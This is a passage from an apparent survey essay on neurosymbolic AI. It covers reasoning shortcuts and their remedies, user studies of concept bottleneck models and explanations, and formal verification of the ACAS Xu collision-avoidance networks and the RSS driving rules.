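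In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) counted the solutions that exist when the training data has no errors and covers every combination of concepts. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers.

For the car, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. Suppose we add a third concept, "green light", and the car may go only if the green light is on and the other two concepts are off. Seven combinations then lead to "stop", and the number of solutions rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

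These counts show what a network could learn but don't predict what it will learn. They do show that high accuracy on answers isn't evidence of correct concepts. The survey includes a theorem by Yang and colleagues that, unless each answer fits exactly one combination of concepts, a network can have zero loss on the answers while its loss on the concepts grows without limit, because it can be almost certain of the wrong concepts.

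### Four conditions behind shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues traced the number of shortcuts to four features of a learning task:

- **The rules.** With two yes-or-no concepts a and b, coded as 1 and 0, the rule "answer = 2a + b" gives a different answer for each of the four combinations and allows no shortcuts. The rule "answer = a or b" gives "yes" for three of them.
- **The combinations in the training data.** More combinations usually leave fewer shortcuts, as the digit sums showed.
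- **The training objective.** Developers can add a second task, such as reconstructing the image from its concepts. A network that reads two different digits as the same one can't reconstruct both. In the digit example, this leaves 36 of the 60 assignments.
- **The network's architecture.** If one network reads both digits of a pair together, it can swap them without changing the sum. If it reads each image separately, it cannot.

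How much each feature matters depends on the task. Suppose the concepts are three bits, each 0 or 1, and the answer is whether their sum is odd. Four combinations of bits give each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions fit even complete data. Requiring perfect reconstruction cuts this to 576. Using the same network to read each bit separately leaves only the correct solution, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits turns an odd sum into an even one. With two bits, the swap doesn't change the answer, so the shortcut is still possible.

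### When correct concepts are guaranteed

Other theorems give conditions that guarantee a system has learned the correct concepts. The first requires that only the intended assignment fits the rules and data, and that the system reaches the best possible score on the answers. When the system divides its confidence between two readings that lead to different answers, it must also be less certain of its answer than it would be with the better reading alone. Probabilistic logic satisfies this last condition, as do suitable versions of fuzzy logic.

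Real networks never reach the best possible score exactly. A second theorem, by Wang and colleagues, allows for some error but has stricter conditions. The same network must read each object separately, and when all the objects have the same value, the rule must give a different answer for each possible value. Sums of two digits qualify, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different.

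Under these conditions, when the error rate on answers is small, the error rate on concepts is at most a constant times its kth root, where k is the number of objects. Halving this limit requires cutting the error rate on answers by a factor of 4 with two digits (from 4% to 1%, for example) and by a factor of 32 with five. The guarantee relies on examples that repeat a digit, like "4" + "4" = 8. Random pairs include such examples, but a selected training set may not.

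Developers can also check a task for reasoning shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) wrote a program that searches for a second assignment that fits the rules, and proved that its verdict is always correct. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

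They also show that a quick test, checking whether any two names can be swapped without breaking a rule, is not enough. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. No two names can be swapped, but all three can shift together, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules.

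When the program finds a shortcut, a second program adds rules until only the intended assignment remains. Finding the smallest set of extra rules is NP-hard, so the second program uses a set that works but may not be the smallest. Both programs need explicit rules and assume that each network output stands for one fixed concept.

### Answer scores beside concept scores

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn the shortcuts that the theorems show are possible. They used three methods: DeepProbLog, which derives answers through a layer of probabilistic logic; the semantic loss, a soft constraint; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic.

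The first experiments used complete training data for the three-bit task and for sums of two digits, and included only training runs with nearly perfect answers. Every run on the three-bit task had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of runs on the sums, depending on the system. A simple change to the architecture, separating the bits or digits, eliminated the shortcuts on both tasks.

It was not enough when the training data left out combinations. In a harder test, the systems read each digit separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In the table, each cell gives the F1 score for the sums, then the F1 score for the digits, both out of 100:

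| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Even use of all ten digits | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and even use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
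| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

A network that guessed digits at random would be right about 10% of the time. Scores near zero therefore mean that the networks had learned a consistent but wrong code, in which almost every digit had another digit's name. No single remedy fixed this for any of the systems. Combinations of remedies worked well for two of them, but the semantic loss never scored above 61.5 on concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because it predicts the sum with a separate neural layer, which constrains the network less.

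The benchmark BDD-OIA tests the same problem on real driving scenes. A system has to choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left or turn right) using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "road clear". Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees compliance with the rules, for example that a car can't stop and move forward at once. They compared it with CBM-AUC, an earlier model that learns the named concepts alongside some unnamed ones and turns them into actions with a simple learned layer:

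| System | F1 score, actions | F1 score, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a push towards varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained only on concept labels | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The version with the best action score had poor concepts. The version without any remedy had the worst concepts, and for some actions it gave every scene the same combination of concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3, so a developer who chose a version by its action score would pick one with badly grounded concepts.

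Some concepts were wrong because they are hard to recognise in these images, not because of shortcuts. Even a network trained only to recognise the concepts scored 60.3. The labels are partly responsible, since annotators had marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent in many scenes. The best concept score came from CBM-AUC, which has no symbolic rules, so good concepts on this benchmark came from training on concept labels rather than from symbolic reasoning.

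MNIST-Half, a task from the test library rsbench, is small enough to check by hand. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of naming the digits get all four sums right, but two of them name only two of the five digits correctly. Each of these two also gives two different digits the same name, so requiring every digit to have its own name would rule them out. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reports that tying each network output to one specific logical statement significantly reduced such errors compared with earlier methods.

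rsbench also includes a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a network on it. The estimate is approximate and assumes that the network reads each object separately.

### Pathfinder and the single dot

The clearest example of a shortcut comes from a test by Richards and colleagues, whose comparisons on digits, leaves and speech appear in the section on perception networks. In Pathfinder, a system has to decide whether a line connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The plain network answered directly. In the symbolic version, a network first estimated whether each of the 1,024 pixels had a dot and whether a line joined each of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. A logic program then worked out whether the dots were connected, using only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer.

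| Version | Accuracy | Average calibration gap | Largest calibration gap | Accuracy lost to attack | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.726 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 71.3% | 0.208 |
| Symbolic, k = 1 | 0.727 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 97.1% | 0.021 |
| Symbolic, k = 3 | 0.734 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 99.0% | 0.007 |

The versions had nearly the same accuracy and calibration. Richards and colleagues plotted the symbolic version's dots and lines on top of the images. The network had placed the same circuit of lines in the same region of every image, and it switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. It had solved the puzzle internally, as the plain network did, and used the logic program only to pass on the result, so a trace of its reasoning would show a path that wasn't in the image.

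Richards and colleagues classed the symbolic systems as more interpretable from the start because these systems have an intermediate representation and a trace. The Pathfinder model is also interpretable by that standard, so the standard requires little.

Under the same 3% limit per pixel as on the digits, the attack removed 97% to 99% of the symbolic version's accuracy, compared with 71% of the plain network's. Richards and colleagues link this weakness to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker only has to flip one dot, but they had no symbolic version with correctly grounded dots for comparison. Under attack, the symbolic versions also did worse than the plain networks on leaves and spoken words, where nobody reported a shortcut, and better on digit arithmetic. The attacks on Pathfinder ran for only ten steps because the symbolic version was slow, so a longer attack might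 have narrowed the gap.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and sometimes a few are enough. In the digit example, only the 4 and the 3 need labels, because the sums then determine the 5 and the 2. Takemura and colleagues proved that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of assignments that fit. In the worst case, people have to label every ambiguous concept.

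A network that reads a whole scene at once can need far more labels. It can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread the others, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Vision-language models could supply the labels cheaply, but the survey cites studies from 2025 in which they misidentified basic visual concepts. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but any that remain would end up in the training data.

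Training on several tasks at once can teach a system the intended concepts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained the three systems on the sums and products of three pairs of digits. With sums alone, every system had a concept score of 0.0, even though the semantic-loss system scored 99.5 on the sums. With products alone, concept scores ranged from 38 to 78. With both, all concept and answer scores were 98.3 or higher.

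How many assignments remain depends on which tasks are added. In the example with four images, adding the label "which digit is larger" leaves 15 of the 60 assignments. Adding products instead leaves four, because swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. (The survey mistakenly says that sums and products leave only the intended assignment.) Adding both the comparison and the products leaves one. Someone has to find such a combination and pay for labels on each task, and for driving it is far from obvious what the extra tasks would be.

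Prototypes need fewer labels because developers choose only a few example images for each concept. The network then assigns a concept according to how close a new image is to those examples in its internal representation. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that this can rule out as many shortcuts as full concept labels do, provided that the images of each concept form a clearly separate cluster. According to the survey, both prototypes and concept labels eliminated shortcuts in tests with handwritten digits and simple shapes, but neither did so on BDD-OIA, which contains real street scenes.

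The remaining approach is to make a system report uncertainty about concepts whose meaning its training doesn't determine. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different meanings for the concepts. For the car, one network might label everything that requires stopping "red light", while another labels it "pedestrian". When the car meets a pedestrian, the networks' average is 50% for each concept, although they all agree that the car must stop. In an ambulance, the 50% reading for "pedestrian" would be a reason to stay stopped.

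The independence assumption from the traffic light example makes this kind of doubt hard to express. Suppose a system sees a 1 and a 0 and has learned only to tell whether two digits differ. It should give 50% each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it treats the digits as independent, however, half of the probability goes to (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it no longer predicts with certainty that the digits differ. Bears avoids this problem by averaging several networks, and NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids it with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step.

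Neither method removes a shortcut, and both take more computation than ordinary training. They are mainly useful for showing which concepts need labels. The survey reports that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts took fewer labels to improve the concepts than standard methods of choosing what to label.

All of these remedies assume that people supply the rules. Some systems learn both the concepts and the rules from data, including many concept bottleneck models, which base their answers only on a layer of named concepts. These systems can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still get the right answers, so they have many more possible shortcuts. Concept labels improve the concepts these systems learn but don't necessarily help them learn the right rules.

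### Whether visible concepts help inspectors

Richards and colleagues offer a good reply to these objections. They could plot the Pathfinder model's dots and lines, so they could see that it was solving the puzzle in an unintended way. The plain network may have solved it in an equally strange way, but it had no named parts to compare with the image. On this view, even a wrong trace is better than none, because people can check it.

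The reply is correct as long as inspectors compare the concepts with the images, since a log of concepts and decisions would look consistent even if the network misread the images. This takes little work for common concepts. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames and the network misreads all of them, checking 59 random frames gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they appear in 0.1% of frames, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. Pathfinder was also an easy case, because a dot has an exact position and anyone can see whether it is there. People are more likely to disagree about many driving concepts, such as whether the road is clear.

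Inspectors can save some of this work by training several networks on the same task and comparing their concepts. If the networks all give the right answers but disagree about a concept, the training hasn't determined what that concept means. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

The fix depends on the type of fault inspectors find. If the network has consistently swapped two concepts, developers can swap the names back. But if it has merged pedestrians and red lights into one concept, renaming can't separate them, so developers have to retrain the network.

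## Studies with people who use rule-based and concept-based models

Only studies with participants can show whether visible concepts and rules help people understand a network and catch its mistakes.

Such studies measure at least four things: which explanations people prefer, how much they trust a system, how well they can predict what it will do, and how often they notice its errors. The results can conflict, because people may like a tidy explanation that leads them to accept wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice.

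Most of the studies test named concepts without any logical rules. The few that test rules come at the end of this section.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The second stage is often a weighted sum, which doesn't rule out any answer, so these models don't contain symbolic constraints. But Marra and colleagues compare them to neurosymbolic systems, in which the concepts form a similar bottleneck between perception and rules. Studies of concept bottleneck models are therefore indirect evidence about those systems.

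A user can intervene by overwriting a concept, and the model then recalculates its answer. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a bird photo in which the network misses a striped chest. Suppose the model has to tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow and uses these invented weights, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

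score = −1.5 + 2 × striped chest + 1 × white throat

probability of Savannah = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the network detects only the white throat, the score is −0.5 and the probability of Savannah is 38%, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". If the user switches on "striped chest", the score rises to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, and the prediction changes to "Savannah". But if the user has mistaken shadows on a Le Conte's sparrow for stripes, this change makes a correct prediction wrong.

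### Corrections that are always right

Many tests of intervention involve no people. In the original test of concept bottleneck models, a program replaced the model's wrong concept predictions with the true values from the dataset, and the model's accuracy rose.

Researchers still simulate human corrections when they test models. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from "human intervention", but a program made every correction. The program added a concept typical of the correct class to each image's description, so it needed the correct answer in advance. *TRACE* (2026) tested a model on brain tumour scans. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones raised the model's score by 26 points in one of five splits of the data. In another split, where the model was already good, two corrections were enough to reach the maximum.

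These tests show that a model responds to correct information, but not whether users would notice the wrong concepts, know the right values, or bother to enter them.

### Skin doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues ran two studies at Cardiff University in which people made the corrections themselves (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025).

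In the first study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photos and decided whether each photo showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. The model gave its own diagnosis, which was right for 70% of the photos, and listed 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". A slider beside each concept let the doctor change its value. Half the doctors also saw heat maps of the image regions behind each concept.

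Seven of the doctors used the sliders. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the doctors agreed with the model. On photos where the doctors changed nothing, they agreed with it 82% of the time, more than its accuracy justified. On photos where they moved a slider, they agreed with its first diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that such interventions help people match their trust to the model's accuracy.

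That conclusion is doubtful, because the doctors chose when to intervene and may have done so when they already disagreed with the model. Agreeing with the model as often as it is right is also weak evidence of good judgement. If the model is right on seven of ten photos and a doctor agrees with it on seven, the doctor could score 100% by accepting only the right answers, or 40% by accepting all three wrong answers and rejecting three right ones.

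The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model's advice. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often the players chose the best move, leaving out the groups that also saw heat maps:

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
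|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play, but the effect was only just significant in a one-sided test. Using the sliders had no significant effect. Each group had 13 people, so the last two rows are averages over very few players. All the groups with the accurate model did worse than they would have by simply following its advice.

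People's corrections differed most from the simulated ones in their effect on the model's answers. In most groups, people's changes made the concepts more accurate, but the answers improved only for the inaccurate blackjack model. The other two models' answers stayed about the same or got worse. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently from people, so participants corrected concepts that mattered to them but had little effect on the answer. Participants also moved some sliders just to see what would happen.

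The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants rated the explanations on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. Players with the accurate model rated them 0.74 when they saw no concepts and 0.78 when they did. The doctors' average was 0.68, which is typical for this questionnaire. Furby and colleagues still conclude that the models are more interpretable than ordinary networks, partly because people explored the concepts and made fewer changes as they gained experience. But they never tested whether participants could predict the model's next answer, so fewer changes could mean better understanding or less interest. They acknowledge that participants may have lost interest, but point out that players kept correcting wrong concepts at a steady rate.

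### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues criticised the Cardiff studies for their small groups, for using sliders on concepts that are either true or false, and for having no group that worked without the model. Their own two studies had 705 participants. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they told apart the two sparrows from the example above. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

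| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts added two or three points to the effect of seeing the answer, and neither difference was significant. The best groups scored only slightly above the 80% that anyone could have reached by accepting every answer.

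The most encouraging result is that people who saw the model's concepts were better at catching its errors. They were right on 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Advocates of interpretability hope for this benefit, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

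People also changed concepts the model got wrong more often than those it got right, but they left most of the mistakes in place. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where it is less clear whether a concept applies, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In both studies, more than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

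People who edited concepts were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Those who edited may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation can't explain everything, because leaving out the inactive users made no difference in the email study. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since careful looking may help more with birds than with emails.

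Trust did not rise with accuracy. In both studies, people who edited concepts were less likely than those who saw only the answer to say that the system could outperform a novice. A developer who judged the design by trust alone would therefore have rejected the version that worked best with sparrows. The people who edited concepts had seen more of the system's mistakes, so their lower opinion may have been justified.

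### Editing a list of interests

Concept editing had its largest reported benefit in a system that recommends research papers. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) asked 20 computer science researchers to name papers or authors that interested them. The system turned these into a list of topics that the researchers could edit, then ranked new papers by that list.

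Editing improved ranking quality by 20% to 47% in relative terms, depending on the measure. The largest gain was in a score for the top five papers, which rose from 50.9 to 74.8 out of 100.

A comparison system had no concepts and only let participants remove papers from the set their recommendations were based on. Its rankings improved by 18% to 40%, and the two systems' gains did not differ significantly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving people some way to adjust their recommendations, with or without concepts.

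The researchers had each deleted about five wrong or redundant topics before the first ranking. After that, they mostly selected topics to focus on or exclude, so the gain also did not come from fixing the model's mistakes. This is good evidence of control, but it doesn't carry over easily to medicine or driving. People know best which papers interest them, whereas a doctor who overwrites a concept can be wrong about the patient.

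### When examples worked better than concepts

An older experiment shows that concepts can work badly when they have no names. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) recruited 240 people to work out which features a network used to tell apart two kinds of cartoon animal built from blocks. They analysed the answers of 192 participants. The researchers knew the correct answer because they had created the images. The network relied on the position of the legs, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks, but not on the background or the animal's posture.

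One group saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's predictions. A second saw how an image would have to change to alter the prediction. A third saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, each shown as a row of images with highlighted regions. Participants then judged whether each of the five features was relevant:

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Images sorted by prediction | 80.8% |
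| Altered images | 84.5% |
| Automatically extracted concepts | 32.2% |

People scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the concepts misled them. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so people could not tell whether colour, shape or posture mattered. Sixt and colleagues had expected this weakness.

The result doesn't apply directly to concept bottleneck models, because their concepts have names and determine the answer. But it shows that an explanation should have to outperform a simple display of inputs and predictions, which takes far less work to build.

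### Explanations that people accept too easily

Other recent experiments tested explanations in ordinary language instead of concepts or rules. They found that explanations can make people rely more on a system without making them better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased trust and reliance, and people who saw them were worse at detecting errors.

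Explanations don't always have this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that they help when a task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easier to check. It suggests that logical explanations had no benefit in an earlier experiment partly because they were too complicated to understand. Bogani and colleagues' results fit this account, since editing concepts helped with birds, which were unfamiliar but had visible features, and not with emails, which were familiar but had vague cues.

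### Reading a logical explanation

Few researchers have shown people logical formulas, and some of those who did collected only opinions. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people saw formulas that describe what activates individual neurons and rated how well each formula matched some images. These ratings don't show whether a reader could use a formula to predict the network's behaviour.

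In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested how well people could predict a logic program's classifications. They showed 99 people examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti that the program had classified, with the reasons for each classification. For example, one cactus was classified as slow-growing because it had many arms, few spines and a thick stem, among other features. Participants then classified six new cases in each domain without explanations.

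Some people saw the program's full reasoning and others saw simplified versions. Grouping details that lead to the same conclusion, such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat, made people more accurate. Removing details shared by all the examples didn't significantly affect accuracy. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance. People who saw explanations with both simplifications answered faster.

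People rated the explanations as equally useful, even though some worked better than others, so asking which one they preferred would have missed the benefit. But every group received some explanation, and the study can't show that logical reasons are better than examples alone. It also involved no neural network. Participants read each plant's attributes from a table, so they never had to deal with concepts that a network had identified wrongly.

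*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that exposes part of this problem for mathematical proofs. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and language models translate it into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The system then translates the result back to show the student how it interpreted each step, because a valid check is useless if it applies to a statement the student didn't mean. A study with 23 participants examined which features helped students revise their proofs. It did not test whether a proof trace helps people understand a neural network.

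### Finding the gap in a specification

The most direct test of symbolic constraints is *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which 62 people checked rules for players in a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical values and time limits to the operators for "always" and "eventually". Winning meant reaching the flag, bringing it home and avoiding opponents. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey them.

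Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, which suggests that the notation was not the main obstacle. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Overall, participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

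The pattern of errors matters more than the average. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but most of their answers were wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Such a specification has the kind of gap that the scope objection describes. For example, a rule that sends a player to the flag and back may look complete to a reader who doesn't notice that it permits a route through an opponent.

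Only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, and everyone had to judge the rules by reading them, so professional engineers with verification tools would probably do better. In this game, a program could find gaps in the rules by searching for a plan that obeys them and still loses, because winning was defined exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of safe driving, so people still have to judge whether a car's rules leave something out.

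## Reports from deployed and near-deployed systems

Engineers have written formal rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for self-driving cars and for a commercial service that checks chatbot answers. These cases are closer to everyday use than the experiments described so far, but most of the published evidence consists of proofs, simulations and benchmark scores. The main papers do not compare real accidents or customer losses with and without the rules.

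### The ACAS Xu networks

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

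Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The fifth, "clear of conflict", means no turn is needed. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude.

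*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten formal properties of these networks. Before deployment, a program searches for an input that breaks a property. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Unlike a shield, this check does nothing while the system runs.

| Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
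| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
| Slower intruder close ahead, moving away | Not "clear" | 42 | Held for all |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
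| Distant intruder, same altitude | "Clear" | 1 | Held |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| Nearby intruder after a weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| Distant intruder after a strong left | "Clear" | 1 | Held |

The failure after a weak left confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. After the 35 failures on the second property, they dropped the rule instead of changing the networks, because they accepted the networks' strong preference for repeating their previous advisory.

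The properties are still a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes them and limits each check to 116 seconds, although some of the original checks took days.

But the properties cover narrow ranges of inputs. The property for an intruder approaching from close ahead applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the proof is correct but has almost no bearing on whether the aircraft collide.

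### One encounter over 61 seconds

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it delivers the result people want. Here people want aircraft not to collide, which depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response.

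In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

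Bak and Tran's program starts from every possible near collision and works backwards one second at a time, finding the earlier positions and advisories that could have led to it. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid. If it reaches a point outside the system's 60,760-foot range, it has found a complete unsafe encounter. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

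The program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one of them, the drone flies at 114 feet per second and a much faster intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, at the same altitude. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path. From the starting positions and speeds, one can calculate that the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight on. Instead, this happens:

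| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Advisory | Drone's total turn so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict | 0° |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0° |
| 30 | 31,859 | Weak right | 34.5° |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5° |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5° |

The system turns the drone back into the intruder's path over 54 consecutive turn advisories, each of which changes the inputs for the next. No single advisory causes the near collision, since a weak turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees in a second.

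None of the ten properties covers this encounter, although one seems to, because it requires "clear" for a distant intruder at the same altitude. Katz and colleagues proved this property for the network that later issued the first right turn here, and the distance, direction and speeds at that moment are all within the property's range. But the formal version applies only if the intruder's heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the drone's, which is less than 0.1% of possible headings. In this encounter, the two headings were only 17 degrees apart. An engineer who relied on the property's short description would wrongly expect it to rule out the turn.

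Random testing rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case in which the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This is about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof took 32 minutes and covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near collision.

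A related system advises pilots to climb or descend. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that earlier researchers had proved a neural version of it correct in some special cases and incorrect in others.

Developers of collision-avoidance systems compare simulated near collisions with and without the system. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole system, not of proving properties of its networks. Bak and Tran point out that a system can lower the total number of near collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Neither their paper nor *Reluplex* reports flights or compares collision rates for networks that passed the checks and networks that did not. The unsafe encounters come from an early prototype, so they are not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

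### A safe distance between cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known set of formal rules for driving. RSS expresses in mathematics common-sense rules such as not hitting a car from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. The rules don't depend on how a car chooses its actions, so they can restrict a learned driving policy as a shield does.

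For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

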